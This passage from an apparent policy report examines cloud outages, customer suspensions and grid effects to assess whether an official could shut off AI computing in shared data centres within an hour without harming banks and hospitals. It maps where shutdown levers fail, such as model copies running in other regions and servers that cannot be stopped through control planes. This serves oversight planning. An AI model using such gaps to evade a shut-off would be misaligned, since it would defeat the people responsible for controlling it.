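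It is harder to judge whether the results would hold at a larger scale. The hypothetical mixed site has 90 MW of AI load, about 700 times the London cluster's 130 kW. Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius call the London trial a pilot, and expect cooling to complicate control when the software manages thousands of accelerators. Cutting tens of megawatts within seconds can also disturb the grid, which would be a reason to spread the reduction over more of the hour.

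The largest remaining gap in the evidence concerns sites that run both AI and other services. Google's 2021 experiment took place in that setting but delayed only a little work on ordinary processors. Flex acts on mixed rooms but has a different purpose. The accelerator trials measured effects on the AI work but not on the services running beside it. A provider could fill much of this gap with existing methods. It could pick a zone where accelerators and essential services share buildings, stop every accelerator job there on randomly chosen days, and compare payment failures and the time it takes to open a patient record with those on ordinary days. *HiLO* (2026), a paper on lowering the quality of Bing's results to free capacity, lists measures that would suit such a test, including whether basic functions stay available and whether the same query still gets the same answer. The stop would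 need to last at least a full day, because a three-hour afternoon test would miss the effect on a hospital program that calls an AI model only at night.

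## Outages that cut power to whole sites

None of those trials shut down a whole building. Accidents have done so several times, at sites hosting systems for banks and public services, and they are the closest evidence of what would happen if an official resorted to cutting a whole site's power. The best documented case happened in London on 20 October 2026, at a site that hosts one of the three zones in Google's London region.

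### How the London site lost power

A routine generator test on 14 October had revealed problems, and engineers opened the circuit breaker on feed B, one of the site's two utility feeds, to make repairs. That left feed A carrying the whole load, according to Google Cloud's incident report.

At 6:53 a.m. on 20 October, an underground cable failed outside the site and feed A went dead. The batteries took over, and a controller should then have started the generators, but it never sent the start signal. Feed B's breaker was open, so that feed delivered nothing to the site. The controller's sensors were on the utility's side of the breaker, where the cable was still live. Its program checked for voltage but not whether the breaker was closed, so it registered a healthy supply. There was a backup controller, but it ran the same program and used the same sensors.

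When staff tried to transfer the load remotely, the control system blocked the command because of the same false reading. They then began switching to the site's standby utility connection, but the batteries ran out before they finished. At 7 a.m. the zone's servers, storage and network equipment lost power.

A power cut ordered by an official would leave a building in much the same state, with no utility supply, no generators and drained batteries. As with the blocked command, an automatic safeguard may stop staff who have an hour to switch off a site, so they need a manual procedure that they have practised. Google has since rewritten its emergency procedure for losing utility power, and the London site's staff practise it twice a shift.

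### Who was affected

The clearest evidence of public harm comes from banks. Revolut, a digital bank, listed card payments and cash withdrawals as disrupted, according to KSL's *Google Cloud outage in UK eases after impacting digital banks*. HSBC acknowledged that some customers had trouble reaching its services, and Lloyds said it expected to be back to normal soon. Halifax also reported disruption, according to ABC News' *Google Cloud outage hits UK banks* (2026).

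The courts lost some remote hearings. Tom's Guide's *Google Cloud is down in the UK* carries a statement from the courts service that the video platform it uses for some of these hearings had a fault. The service told people who could not join to contact the court directly, so there was at least a manual fallback.

The evidence on hospitals and deliveries is much weaker. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) includes hospitals among those affected but names none. NHS England and the parcel company DPD appeared on Downdetector, a website that collects reports of problems from users and other sources, and neither immediately answered reporters' questions. A delivery company can keep delivering while its website is down, at least for a morning. Royal Mail also appeared on Downdetector but said its letters and parcels were unaffected.

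These reports show that losing one zone can stop card payments at a large digital bank, but they don't show that it stopped patient care. They also don't give the number of failed payments, which an official would want to know before choosing to cut power to a similar site.

### Eighty minutes without power

Power returned to the data halls at 8:20 a.m., 80 minutes after the batteries ran out. The main disruption lasted six hours and eight minutes, until 1:08 p.m., so more than three quarters of it came after the power was back.

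Storage was the main reason. A disk that loses power while writing may hold incomplete data, and the provider has to check and repair it before customers can use it safely. Google's software began rescheduling computing jobs at 8:40, and network equipment was running by 8:45. The storage devices began recovering from their abrupt stop at 8:50. There were many of them, and engineers held back services that would have added to the strain. They waited until 11:45 to start letting customers' traffic back into the zone, a little at a time.

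By 1:08 p.m., 99.5 per cent of virtual machines were working. A few databases took until the evening.

Even a brief power cut can interrupt service for hours, because recovery continues long after the power returns. In the London interruption, the power was off for 80 minutes and recovery took another 288. If the power had been off for only ten minutes and recovery had taken the same time, customers would still have lost about five hours of service. An official who cut a site's power on a false alarm and immediately reversed the order would therefore not shorten the hospital's outage by much.

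A planned cut could do less harm than an unplanned outage. With an hour's notice, the provider could stop new work, let storage finish writing and shut the machines down in order. It could also leave storage running and cut only the accelerator racks, if those are on separate circuits.

Restoring power could also restart the AI. Google's software started rescheduling jobs 20 minutes after power returned, and jobs in Dataflow, its service for processing large amounts of data, resumed without data loss. During the outage, customers' requests to cancel Dataflow jobs in the affected zone went unanswered, which is another reason to block AI jobs before cutting the power.

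### The zones that kept their power

Only one of the three London zones lost electricity. Google designs its regional services to survive the loss of one zone, and some did. Bigtable, a database service, automatically switched customers who had copies running in several zones to the working copies, because those copies and the spare capacity were already in place. Other customers had trouble even though their own zone had power or they had paid for protection across zones. Google Cloud gives two main causes for these problems.

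Automatic failover began nine minutes after the power loss and moved so many databases, queries and programs at once that they filled the available capacity in the other zones. Requests queued or failed, and some customers could not get new servers to replace the ones they had lost.

Simple arithmetic shows how quickly the room runs out. Suppose three equal zones are each running at a fraction *u* of capacity when one fails. The largest share of the lost work that the other two can absorb is

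*share* = 2 × (1 − *u*) ÷ *u*

If one of three equal zones loses power, the other two can take all of its work when each zone is two-thirds full, half when each is 80 per cent full, and less than a quarter when each is 90 per cent full. These figures are hypothetical, and many customers never try to move, which leaves more room for those who do. But if an official cut a zone's power without first blocking the AI, a chatbot's general servers would compete with a bank's for the remaining capacity.

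The London engineers gave priority for that room to customers with active reservations, who had already booked capacity. Like ranking jobs by monetary value, this could put an AI developer with a large booking above a clinic with none.

The other cause was that control planes serving the whole region depended on components in the zone that had lost power. They kept sending requests there without getting responses until engineers routed traffic around the zone. Customers elsewhere in the region had trouble creating, changing or deleting some resources. The official might need those functions to stop AI jobs in the other two zones.

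Automatic failover did not always restore databases promptly. AlloyDB, a Google database product, is designed to switch to another zone automatically if the customer has paid for that protection. The notice that triggers the switch came late, and some databases took up to 95 minutes to begin switching. About 4 per cent started but stalled, so staff had to recover them manually. Cloud SQL, another Google database product, began its failovers immediately, and those with healthy disks finished. Most of the rest were delayed until their disks recovered at about 9 a.m., and a small number until 7 p.m.

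Most of the stalled failovers involved disks that keep a copy of their data in a second zone. Google says the zone failed in an unusual sequence, and that it is looking for extra signals that would let the disks' software detect such a failure. A selective shut-off would also be unusual, because accelerators would go offline across a region while the machines beside them kept running. Failover software may never have had to handle that pattern.

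Apigee, which manages traffic between companies' programs, keeps three copies of its data and works only if at least two are available. For a few clusters, Google's scheduling had mistakenly put two copies in the zone that failed, so those clusters returned errors for more than seven hours. A bank that paid for three zones could not easily have known that it was relying on one.

Human error also spread an earlier outage in this region. The outage began in a different zone, and engineers who meant to steer internal traffic away from that zone steered it away from all three London zones, according to Google Cloud's *Service Health*. The official's order would require similar routing changes under the same pressure.

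Google found no effects outside the London region, so a hospital with a working copy of its records in another region could have kept using it. Copies of an AI model in other regions could also have kept running, which would be a problem for an official trying to stop the model.

### Drone strikes in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, early in the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, drones hit AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates. While fighting a fire at one site, the fire department shut off the building's power supply and its generators, according to AWS statements in 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. AWS then had to wait for permission to switch the power back on.

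The fire marshal in Paris had given a similar order in 2023. Both cases show that people outside the company can quickly black out a data centre when they are on site, whatever the law would allow in an AI emergency. They also show that the company may lose control of the restart. An official who plans a power cut should decide beforehand who can end it, because the hospital cannot begin to recover until the cut ends.

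Drones directly struck two AWS facilities in the UAE, and another drone landed near an AWS facility in Bahrain, according to The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026). Water from firefighting caused further damage. Several large Emirati banks, including Emirates NBD and First Abu Dhabi Bank, had trouble with their apps and phone lines at about the same time. It is unclear whether AWS caused these problems, so these banks are weaker evidence than Revolut is for London.

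AWS first expected recovery to take at least a day. Later that spring, after further strikes, it said repairs to the UAE region would take several months and urged customers to move to other regions. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* reports that AWS also said "some workloads continue to function normally". An official therefore could not assume that a badly damaged region had stopped running AI.

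In September, AWS told customers that it could not restore data held only in one of the three UAE zones, and the Bahrain region was effectively offline (Haranas, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, 2026). The damage in Bahrain had reached several zones, which was more than AWS designs its multi-zone services to withstand (InfoQ, *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones*, 2026). A customer there could have followed the usual advice to spread its records over several zones and still lost them.

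A power cut would not normally do this. The London disks needed hours of repair, but customers got their services back. The Gulf strikes are a better guide to the extreme measures on MIRI's research list, such as electromagnetic pulse weapons, which might destroy a hospital's records along with the AI. The strikes are also a reason for hospitals and banks to keep a copy of their data in another region.

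### A controlled shutdown in the Netherlands

The Dutch failure of July 2026 is the closest of these cases to a planned shutdown because Google Cloud chose to turn machines off, though it did so to protect them from heat.

The grid's voltage dropped for three milliseconds, and breakers opened on both utility feeds to the building, which another company runs. One side of the building's power system switched to its backup supply without interruption. The backup on the other side failed, so three rows of machines had to switch to the working side. Two rows switched successfully, but the third overloaded its breaker and lost power.

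Google traced the overload to a "load deployment discrepancy", which it was still investigating. The phrase suggests that the row's actual load differed from its planned load. Cutting power only to chosen racks depends on similar records of what is installed where. If those records are wrong, a switch meant to stop only accelerators might also stop a hospital's database, or leave some accelerators running.

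Meanwhile the cooling had stopped. The voltage drop knocked out the controller for the chillers, the pumps did not restart, and construction work had taken the spare cooling system out of service. About two hours later the hall reached 44°C. Some storage shut itself down because of the heat. Staff began shutting down the machines of VMware Engine, a service that hosts companies' private clouds, and 55 minutes later they had turned off every machine they could reach.

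That would just meet the official's one-hour deadline. However, the shutdown was small, affecting 24 private clouds belonging to 20 customers, and it missed some machines that staff could not reach in a building that was losing power and cooling. Google is now working to trigger such shutdowns automatically when a hall heats up quickly, and the same mechanism might be useful for an AI shut-off.

Google's report lists interruptions to three products, and the rest of the zone apparently kept running. If so, the outage was a kind of selective shut-off, which was possible because the affected machines were in a separate hall. Accelerators in a separate hall could presumably be shut off the same way.

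Recovery was slow even though staff had turned machines off on purpose. Once the cooling was back, the storage service needed nearly three hours and VMware Engine about five and a half. Customers who rented whole physical servers waited more than ten hours. Staff had to restore the network first, and a technician had to travel to the site to revive the equipment that gives engineers remote access. Heat caused some storage nodes to fail before anyone shut them down, so recovery from a planned shutdown might be faster. Still, the Dutch case is a reason to doubt that a clean shutdown alone would reduce recovery to minutes.

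Two other Google outages lasted about as long. Power and cooling problems in Frankfurt in October 2024 lasted more than 12 hours, according to DCD's *Google Cloud region in Germany suffers 12 hour outage*. A site in Ohio lost utility power in March 2025, and its battery system then failed, according to TechRadar's *A major Google Cloud outage was caused by uninterruptible power supplies being...interrupted*.

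| Outage | What failed | How long services were disrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt, October 2024 | Power and cooling in part of a zone | About 12 hours 40 minutes |
| Ohio, March 2025 | Utility power, then batteries | 6 hours 10 minutes |
| UAE and Bahrain, from March 2026 | Buildings damaged by drones | Months; some data lost for good |
| Netherlands, July 2026 | Backup power for some rows, and cooling | 14 hours 55 minutes |
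| London, October 2026 | Utility power; generators never started | 6 hours 8 minutes |

The shortest disruption in the table lasted just over six hours. The sample is biased, though, because a data centre that loses its utility supply and runs smoothly on generators attracts no attention, and neither does a zone whose customers all fail over successfully. The table shows how long recovery can take after backup power or cooling fails, but not how often failover works.

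### How much AI was on site

None of these incidents shows how much AI computing a power cut would have stopped. The October version of Google's report on the London outage lists Vertex AI Prediction, which runs AI models for customers, among the degraded services. The fuller November version mentions Vertex AI Workbench, a tool for developing models, and two services for chatbots and speech recognition. So the outage disrupted AI and banking together, as a joint shut-off would. But neither version gives the number of accelerators in the zone or the share of its power they used.

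Without that share, we can't compare the other work lost with the AI stopped, as in the earlier calculation for a mixed site. The London zone may have held very little AI, and if so, cutting its power would have been a poor way to stop AI computing. The Dutch hall probably held little too, since the three products that failed there provide general servers and storage.

The accidents also came without warning and stayed local. In London, Google's engineers had only one emergency to handle and could send work to two healthy zones. An order to cut power to many mixed sites within an hour would remove the places that customers fail over to, but the provider would know the cut was coming. Even a few minutes' warning would let it start database failovers before the cut. In London, these began up to 95 minutes late.

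### Effects on the electricity grid

Cutting power to many large data centres at once can also harm people who use no cloud services, because it disturbs the grid. Power stations must produce almost exactly as much electricity as customers use, from one second to the next. If a large load disappears, the stations briefly produce too much, so their generators speed up and the grid's frequency rises above its normal 50 or 60 cycles a second (hertz).

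Engineers estimate the initial rise with a standard formula:

*rise per second* = *f* × *P* ÷ (2 × *H* × *S*)

Here *f* is the normal frequency, *P* the load lost and *S* the capacity of the running generators. *H* is how many seconds the energy stored in their rotation could supply their full output. On a hypothetical 60-hertz grid with 50 GW of generators running and an *H* of four seconds, the sudden loss of a 1 GW campus would make the frequency start to rise by 0.15 hertz a second. Losing three such campuses together would make it start to rise by 0.45 hertz a second. Automatic controls soon reduce the generators' output. If the controls act too slowly, some generators disconnect to avoid damage, and the grid can swing from too much power to too little.

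The same loss barely changes the frequency of a very large grid. The eastern United States grid is many times the size of the hypothetical one, so shutting down a single campus would be unlikely to threaten the whole system. Problems are more likely near the campus, where the voltage rises because lines and equipment set up for a heavy load are suddenly carrying much less.

Neighbouring data centres might then react to the change in voltage. The brief voltage drop in the Netherlands took the Dutch site off the utility supply. Other sites on the same lines would be exposed to a similar disturbance at the same time, and if their protective equipment had similar settings, many might disconnect together and worsen the imbalance. For example, an abrupt cut at Meta's Prometheus campus could force the nearby AWS and Microsoft sites onto batteries and generators, which usually work but failed in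 London.

If the utility cut a site's power, the sudden loss of the whole load could disrupt the grid while the AI kept running on backup generators.

The remedy is to tell the grid operator and then reduce the load gradually. If a 1,000 MW campus took 40 minutes to wind down, its demand would fall by an average of 25 MW a minute, and the operator could lower generation to match. The provider would pause the AI jobs in groups and open the breakers only once little current was flowing. Those 40 minutes are two thirds of the official's hour, so the call to the grid operator has to come near the start. The restart should also be gradual, since a campus that restarts all at once puts a sudden demand on the grid.

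## Outages in shared control software

A data centre with working power and cooling can still fail its customers if the software it shares with other buildings fails. That software admits requests, looks up addresses and starts servers. A minor case occurred in London, where control planes for the whole region kept sending requests to the zone that had lost power. Larger failures of this kind matter for the official's order because a command to stop AI through the control plane would pass through the same software.

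### An empty address record in Virginia

AWS's region in Northern Virginia runs a database service called DynamoDB, which both customers and many other AWS services use. Programs find it by looking up its name in DNS. At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025, the lookup stopped returning an address. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the fault to the software that updates the address record.

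One part of that software, the Planner, regularly writes a plan listing the load balancers that should receive DynamoDB's traffic. Another part, the Enactor, applies the plan to DNS. AWS runs three Enactors, each in its own zone, so that trouble in one zone cannot stop the updates. That night one Enactor was very late in applying an old plan. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use, but by the time it reached DynamoDB's main address, a second Enactor had applied a newer plan there. The late Enactor overwrote the new plan with the old one. The second Enactor then ran its usual clean-up of very old plans, which deleted the one now in use. This removed every address for the service and left the records in a state that none of the Enactors could repair.

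Engineers found the cause within 50 minutes and restored the record by 2:25 a.m. By then the fault had spread to the software that launches virtual servers. That software holds a lease on each physical machine and checks in with it every few minutes, a process that depends on DynamoDB. While DynamoDB was unreachable, leases ran out. When DynamoDB came back, the software had so many leases to renew that the renewals timed out before they could finish, and the queue kept growing. AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m. engineers started limiting new requests and restarting the software on selected machines, and by 5:28 it had leases on every machine in the region.

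New servers could now start, but many had no working network connection because another system had a backlog of network settings to deliver. Health-checking software was testing new servers before their settings arrived, so a server could fail one check and pass the next, and the load balancers kept removing and restoring it. The extra work overloaded the health-checking software. That overload triggered automatic failover between zones, which took more capacity out of use. Engineers turned off automatic failover at 9:36 a.m., and connections recovered.

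| Service | What customers experienced | Pacific time | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynamoDB | Could not make new connections | 11:48 p.m. to 2:40 a.m. | 2 h 52 min |
| Management console | Some could not sign in | 11:51 p.m. to 1:25 a.m. | 1 h 34 min |
| Virtual servers | Errors and failed launches | 11:48 p.m. to 1:50 p.m. | 14 h 2 min |
| Load balancing | Failed connections for some | 5:30 a.m. to 2:09 p.m. | 8 h 39 min |
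| Call centres (Amazon Connect) | Busy tones and dropped calls, with a partial recovery in between | 11:56 p.m. to 1:20 p.m. | 13 h 24 min |
| Data analysis (Redshift) | Some databases unavailable | 11:47 p.m. to 4:05 a.m. on 21 October | 28 h 18 min |

AWS says the main event ended at 2:20 p.m., 14 and a half hours after it began. About four fifths of that time came after engineers had repaired the address record.

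Customers in other regions had trouble mainly because of the identity service. Some could not sign in to the management console in their own region. Redshift customers in every region could not run queries with one common type of AWS credential, because a defect made Redshift use the identity service in Virginia to look up which groups a user belonged to. Those who had set up local users in the database were unaffected. Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use them, although the copies and the Virginia tables went out of sync.

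### A blank policy in every Google region

Google Cloud's outage on 12 June 2025 started in Service Control, the software that checks requests against each customer's policies and quota. Every region has its own copy of Service Control and its own policy store. Google copies changes between the stores almost instantly to keep each customer's quota the same everywhere.

According to the incident report, which Google's customer Ventrata reproduced on its status page, Google added a new kind of quota check on 29 May and released the code one region at a time. The faulty part of the code could run only after a certain kind of policy change, so the gradual release never tested it. Two weeks later, a policy change was made with some fields blank. According to the extract that Willison (2025) posted, the change reached all regions within seconds, and Service Control went into a crash loop everywhere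 because the new code could not handle the blanks.

Google first reported that the outage lasted three hours, according to TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* (2025). All regions recovered within two hours except us-central1 in Iowa, the region that includes Google's AI zone in Nebraska. Cyber Security News' *Google Massive Cloud Outage Linked to API Management System* reports up to seven hours, which may include products that took longer to stabilize.

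Google had released the code region by region, which is a good safeguard, but policy data went to every region at once. If a provider set an AI developer's quota to zero, the change would probably spread just as fast. That would help the official meet the deadline but leave staff almost no time to notice a mistake.

### Microsoft's overloaded gateway

Microsoft's outage of 12 November 2026 occurred in the gateway servers that carry users' traffic to its office services. Many services share these servers, although they are not a control plane. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the outage to a hidden Windows defect in a configuration used by Exchange Online, the email service. The defect came from an update in July. According to Constantin's *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (2026), it made computing processes queue for the same locked resource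 under heavy load until the server ran out of processor time and memory.

The update had run worldwide for more than three months without trouble. Microsoft's load tests had missed the defect because they used machines with fewer processor cores, where the queues are less severe.

Three conditions then coincided. About 15 hours before the outage, Teams, the meetings and messaging service, had moved its traffic onto the gateway that Exchange uses. Nearly 14 per cent of the gateway's servers were out of service, which Microsoft's preliminary report attributed to an unrelated issue the day before and its final report to planned maintenance. North American traffic was also at its daily peak. Microsoft considers this combination normal and says the gateway would have handled it without the defect.

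When a server stopped responding, Microsoft's traffic software sent its users to healthy ones, as it is meant to. If users keep trying, the arithmetic is unforgiving:

*load per server* = *total load* ÷ *number of working servers*

Each remaining server carries about 16 per cent more load than usual when 14 per cent of servers are out, and five times its usual load when 80 per cent are out. More than 80 per cent of the gateway servers stopped responding within two hours. Microsoft divides its infrastructure into units with gaps between them, partly to contain such failures, but a separate issue let this one spread across the gaps and between regions, according to the preliminary report cited in Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026).

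Engineers took three hours to establish that the heavy load came from missing servers, not extra traffic. Restarting servers did not help, because waiting requests overwhelmed them as soon as they returned. According to Spiker (2026), in *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage*, engineers also could not quickly undo the update with their usual tools, which suit recent changes better than one made months before. They wrote a fix, took large groups of servers out of service to apply it, and restarted them before letting traffic back in.

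The outage affected customers for 23 hours and 50 minutes, according to the times in 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. Microsoft declared the incident resolved 12 hours later, after it had dealt with the email backlog.

### What kept running

AWS says virtual servers that were already running in Virginia stayed healthy throughout. Google likewise reported no direct effect on infrastructure customers were already using, according to BTW Media. Both cases support the design principle that work already running should continue without its control plane. AWS also rents out its accelerators as virtual servers, so an AI developer's training run in Virginia could probably have continued through the night.

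The official might not have been able to stop it, either. A physical machine that had lost its lease needed a new one before any virtual server on it could change state, which includes shutting down. If a developer's servers had been ordered stopped at 3 a.m., they could have been running normally but impossible to stop through the usual controls until as late as 5:28. AWS may have had other means, such as cutting their network connections.

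A healthy server is also of little use to a bank if payments cannot reach it. In Virginia, load balancers were removing working servers for several hours. ThousandEyes explains that the fault in Google's outage hit the service that authorises requests, so programs that needed new authorisation failed even if the machines they ran on were working.

Some running work stopped because it depended on regular renewals. Credentials for Redshift databases expired during the outage. Redshift's automatic repair software then tried to replace the underlying machines, but AWS could not launch new ones, which left the databases stuck partway through replacement and some of them unavailable for more than a day. In an Azure fault that began on 30 September 2026, some recently upgraded gateways linking customers' own networks to the cloud could not fetch the settings they needed from their control plane,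 according to Microsoft. A hospital that wants to keep its records available during a control plane failure therefore needs to know what its servers fetch or renew, and how often.

Users had less protection in the Microsoft outage because every request had to pass through a gateway. Mailboxes still existed, but most users could not open them. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Massive Microsoft outage disrupts businesses, government agencies worldwide* that organisations running the older version of Exchange on their own machines were unaffected.

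### AI and essential services

The Virginia failure began at 7:48 a.m. London time on a Monday. Lloyds Bank, Halifax, Bank of Scotland, the UK tax authority HMRC and the AI search company Perplexity all had trouble that day. But a failure that users see is weak evidence that any AI stopped, because a chatbot can go offline when sign-in or storage fails while its accelerators keep running. An outage of this kind would therefore do little for an official worried about an AI agent that is already at work.

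Microsoft's outage disrupted essential services more widely. Haranas lists police departments, schools, governments, OpenAI and Anthropic among those affected. Courts postponed cases, and Britain's National Pharmacy Association warned that pharmacies might process prescriptions more slowly. ABC News' *Microsoft Outlook outage impacts governments, courts, hospitals and universities* (2026) also lists hospital systems, and Education Week's *Microsoft Outage Shows Risks of Relying on a Single Tech Provider* (2026) reports that schools lost communications. The shipping company Maersk and the stock exchange operator Euronext told customers about communication problems. These reports mostly describe organisations losing email and calendars, which can delay a court hearing or a prescription without stopping a patient's treatment.

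The outage affected public services more than frontier AI. OpenAI and Anthropic reported problems with the connectors that let ChatGPT and Claude read a user's Microsoft 365 email or files, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Microsoft's Outlook and Teams outage passes 12 hours*. Copilot, Microsoft's own assistant, lost features that draw on users' mailboxes. These problems don't show that any model stopped running, and a student asking ChatGPT an ordinary question might have noticed nothing.

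Google's outage provides weaker evidence. TechRadar's *We know what caused the recent massive Google Cloud outage* lists Gmail, Drive, Docs, Calendar, the music service Spotify and some services of the network company Cloudflare as affected. None of these is plainly an essential service, though a hospital may rely on Gmail. Requests to Google's hosted AI models presumably failed too, if Service Control checked them like other requests.

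Banks' own systems also fail. On 16 November, four days after Microsoft's outage began, JPMorgan Chase customers could not log in or move money for much of the day. *Six days, six outages* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that the bank blamed a software bug in its on-premises hardware systems. It would therefore be wrong to count this outage as harm from shared clouds. It also shows that a bank that leaves the cloud to avoid a joint shut-off still has shared software on its own premises.

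### The order of recovery

If a shut-off went wrong, the official would want service restored to the hospital first and to the AI developer last. None of the three companies describes restoring customers in order of public need.

AWS came closest to putting essential services first when it was short of capacity for Lambda, a service that runs small programs on demand. Engineers held back background tasks so that requests with somebody waiting for the answer could go first. This would usually have helped card payments, but also questions to chatbots. Because the rule sorted work by urgency and not by who needed it, it would have delayed a clinic's overnight processing of test results along with AI jobs running in the background.

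At Microsoft, the order in which services recovered depended mainly on engineering. Teams, the document services and the Office apps recovered early because they could move to other infrastructure, which Exchange could not do. Asia Pacific began to recover before North America and Europe. Engineers brought servers back in blocks that could exceed half a region, and a police department shares such a block with thousands of other customers. To restore the police first, Microsoft would have had to give them separate gateway servers beforehand or admit only certain customers' requests at the gateway.

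For almost three hours on the first night, AWS customers also could not open or update support cases. AWS had moved its support site to another region as planned, but a system holding account details returned incorrect information, so the site blocked legitimate customers. If an AI shut-off cut off a hospital's service by mistake, the hospital would need a way to reach the provider without signing in to its account.

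### Faults and commands

These outages show that software serving many customers can fail for all of them at once, even across regions. They do not show that a command to stop one AI developer's work would affect other customers in the same way. In each case the trigger set off a hidden defect, and providers routinely change quotas and suspend accounts without causing outages. The three cases cannot be used to estimate a failure rate, because incident reports do not cover the changes that work.

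Some evidence suggests that a narrow change can have wide effects. Another Microsoft failure, in October 2025, disrupted the NatWest and Heathrow websites and paused proceedings in the Scottish Parliament, according to ITPro's *The Microsoft Azure outage explained*. It lasted eight to nine hours. InfoQ's *Azure Front Door Outage* (2025) cites Microsoft's review, which traced the failure to an accidental change to a "tenant configuration", the settings for a customer's part of the service. Microsoft's software for delivering web content worldwide then failed for thousands of other customers.

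Cloudflare's February 2026 failure looks even more like a badly written stop order. Haranas reports that a clean-up job meant to remove only unused blocks of internet addresses treated an empty value as an instruction to remove all blocks. It withdrew about 1,100, roughly a quarter of those customers had brought to the service, before engineers stepped in. The AWS and Google outages also involved empty data, an address record at AWS and policy fields at Google. A provider's shut-off software should therefore reject any order with a blank target and show staff the affected accounts before it acts.

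Larger shutdown orders are also riskier. Cloud providers routinely suspend single accounts, but stopping hundreds of thousands of accelerators within an hour would be unusual. In Virginia, the overloaded network system had to process changes for servers that had stopped as well as for new ones, and a mass shutdown could create a similar backlog. The developer's customers might also keep resending their failed requests, which would put more traffic on the gateways and load balancers that the bank uses.

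A shut-off is safer than Microsoft's failure in one respect. During that failure, fewer and fewer servers had to handle the same work. When a provider stops AI jobs and prevents them from restarting, most of their work disappears, which leaves more capacity for other users.

The provider could reduce the remaining risk by carrying out the order in stages. It might stop the developer's jobs in one small region, watch payments and other services there for ten minutes, and then continue. A fault like Google's, which crashed the software almost at once, would probably show up in the first region, unless the provider had already copied the change to the others. Ten minutes would be too short to reveal a defect like Microsoft's, which did not appear until a busy afternoon. AWS is now limiting how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail. A similar limit on stop commands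 would protect the bank from an order that stopped more than intended, but staff would need authority to raise it, or a legitimate order against a very large developer could miss its deadline.

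## Cases of cutting off one customer or one AI service

Defects like these cut off customers by accident. Providers also cut off customers on purpose, and in three well-documented cases they seem to have affected only the intended customer. Separately, AI services have failed while the clouds around them kept running, which gives some idea of what their users can do without. Both kinds of cases are relevant to an official's order, under which a provider would suspend an AI developer and banks and hospitals would have to manage without its models.

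### AWS and Parler

Parler, a social network that claimed 15 million accounts, signed up with AWS in 2018. On 9 January 2021, three days after the riot at the US Capitol, AWS told Parler that it would suspend its account at 11:59 p.m. on 10 January because Parler was not dealing with posts that encouraged violence. AWS suspended the account that night and Parler went offline, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021).

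Parler therefore had between one and two days' notice, more than AWS had to give. The contract allowed AWS to suspend all or part of a customer's service immediately upon giving notice if the customer broke the terms. AWS chose to suspend all of Parler's service. There is no sign that other customers lost service, but the records of a lawsuit about Parler would be unlikely to mention it if they had.

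Parler complained that AWS had cut it off but not Twitter, which Parler said carried similar posts. AWS replied that it did not host Twitter's feed and so could not have cut it off. An official trying to shut off an AI model faces the same limit, because Amazon cannot shut off a model running on Google's servers.

Rosenblatt (2021) reported in *Parler loses early legal battle to get its Trump-friendly social network back* that ten days after the suspension, Parler still had only a bare-bones web presence, on a Russian-owned service. Rebuilding a large service elsewhere took Parler much longer than the one night AWS took to switch it off. But Parler had depended heavily on one provider. OpenAI and Anthropic rent from several, so either could lose its account at one provider and still have accelerators elsewhere.

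### Microsoft and Nayara Energy

The second case involves an essential supplier, Nayara Energy. The Indian oil company, which is backed by Russia's Rosneft, owns about 8 per cent of India's refining capacity and 7 per cent of its filling stations, according to S&P Global. The European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara on 18 July 2025, and by 28 July Microsoft had cut it off. Nayara complained that it could not reach "its own data, proprietary tools, and products", although it had paid for the licences in full (The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025)).

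Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court. Microsoft restored email and other services just before the hearing, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of*. By 30 July Microsoft had publicly confirmed the restoration and said it was talking to the EU about keeping the service going (Lokmat Times' *Microsoft restores services to Russian oil firm Nayara Energy after court case* (2025)).

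The refinery did cut its output that month. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes the cut to other effects of the sanctions, namely a shortage of fuel storage and shipowners wanting to end their contracts. After Microsoft restored its services, Nayara reported no disruption to its business or damage to its data. While suing, it had called the same services critical and warned of consequences for India's energy supply. Each statement suited the company at the time, but the report of no disruption fits better with the article's explanation for the cut.

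The case is modest evidence that an essential supplier can get through a few days without email and office software. It is weak evidence of how a hospital would cope without patient records, which staff need minute by minute. Because Microsoft restored service so soon, the case also provides little evidence of how quickly a company of Nayara's size could switch providers.

The Nayara case also gives a rough measure of how long it takes to undo a disputed cut-off. Nayara had lawyers, a national court and political weight, and still needed about two days from announcing its suit to get its service back. If a provider suspended a hospital's service by mistake during an AI shut-off, two days would be far too long.

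### Microsoft and an Israeli military unit

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian reported allegations that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store phone calls intercepted from Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft announced a review on 15 August. Some weeks later its president, Brad Smith, told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled "specified" subscriptions belonging to Israel's defence ministry, including particular cloud storage and AI services. He said Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel and other countries in the region would continue.

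This cutoff was narrower than the other two. Microsoft kept the ministry as a customer but stopped some of the services it rented, including AI. A provider could presumably do the same to a bank, switching off its accelerators or its access to a model while leaving its databases running.

Microsoft chose which subscriptions to disable without opening the customer's files. Its reviewers learned from financial statements, internal documents and staff messages that the ministry was using AI services and storage in the Netherlands. That supports the idea that a provider can use business records to identify which services to cut off. However, Smith said the Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not see because of its privacy commitments. Microsoft's records could show which services the ministry rented, but the company needed outsiders to suggest how the unit was using them.

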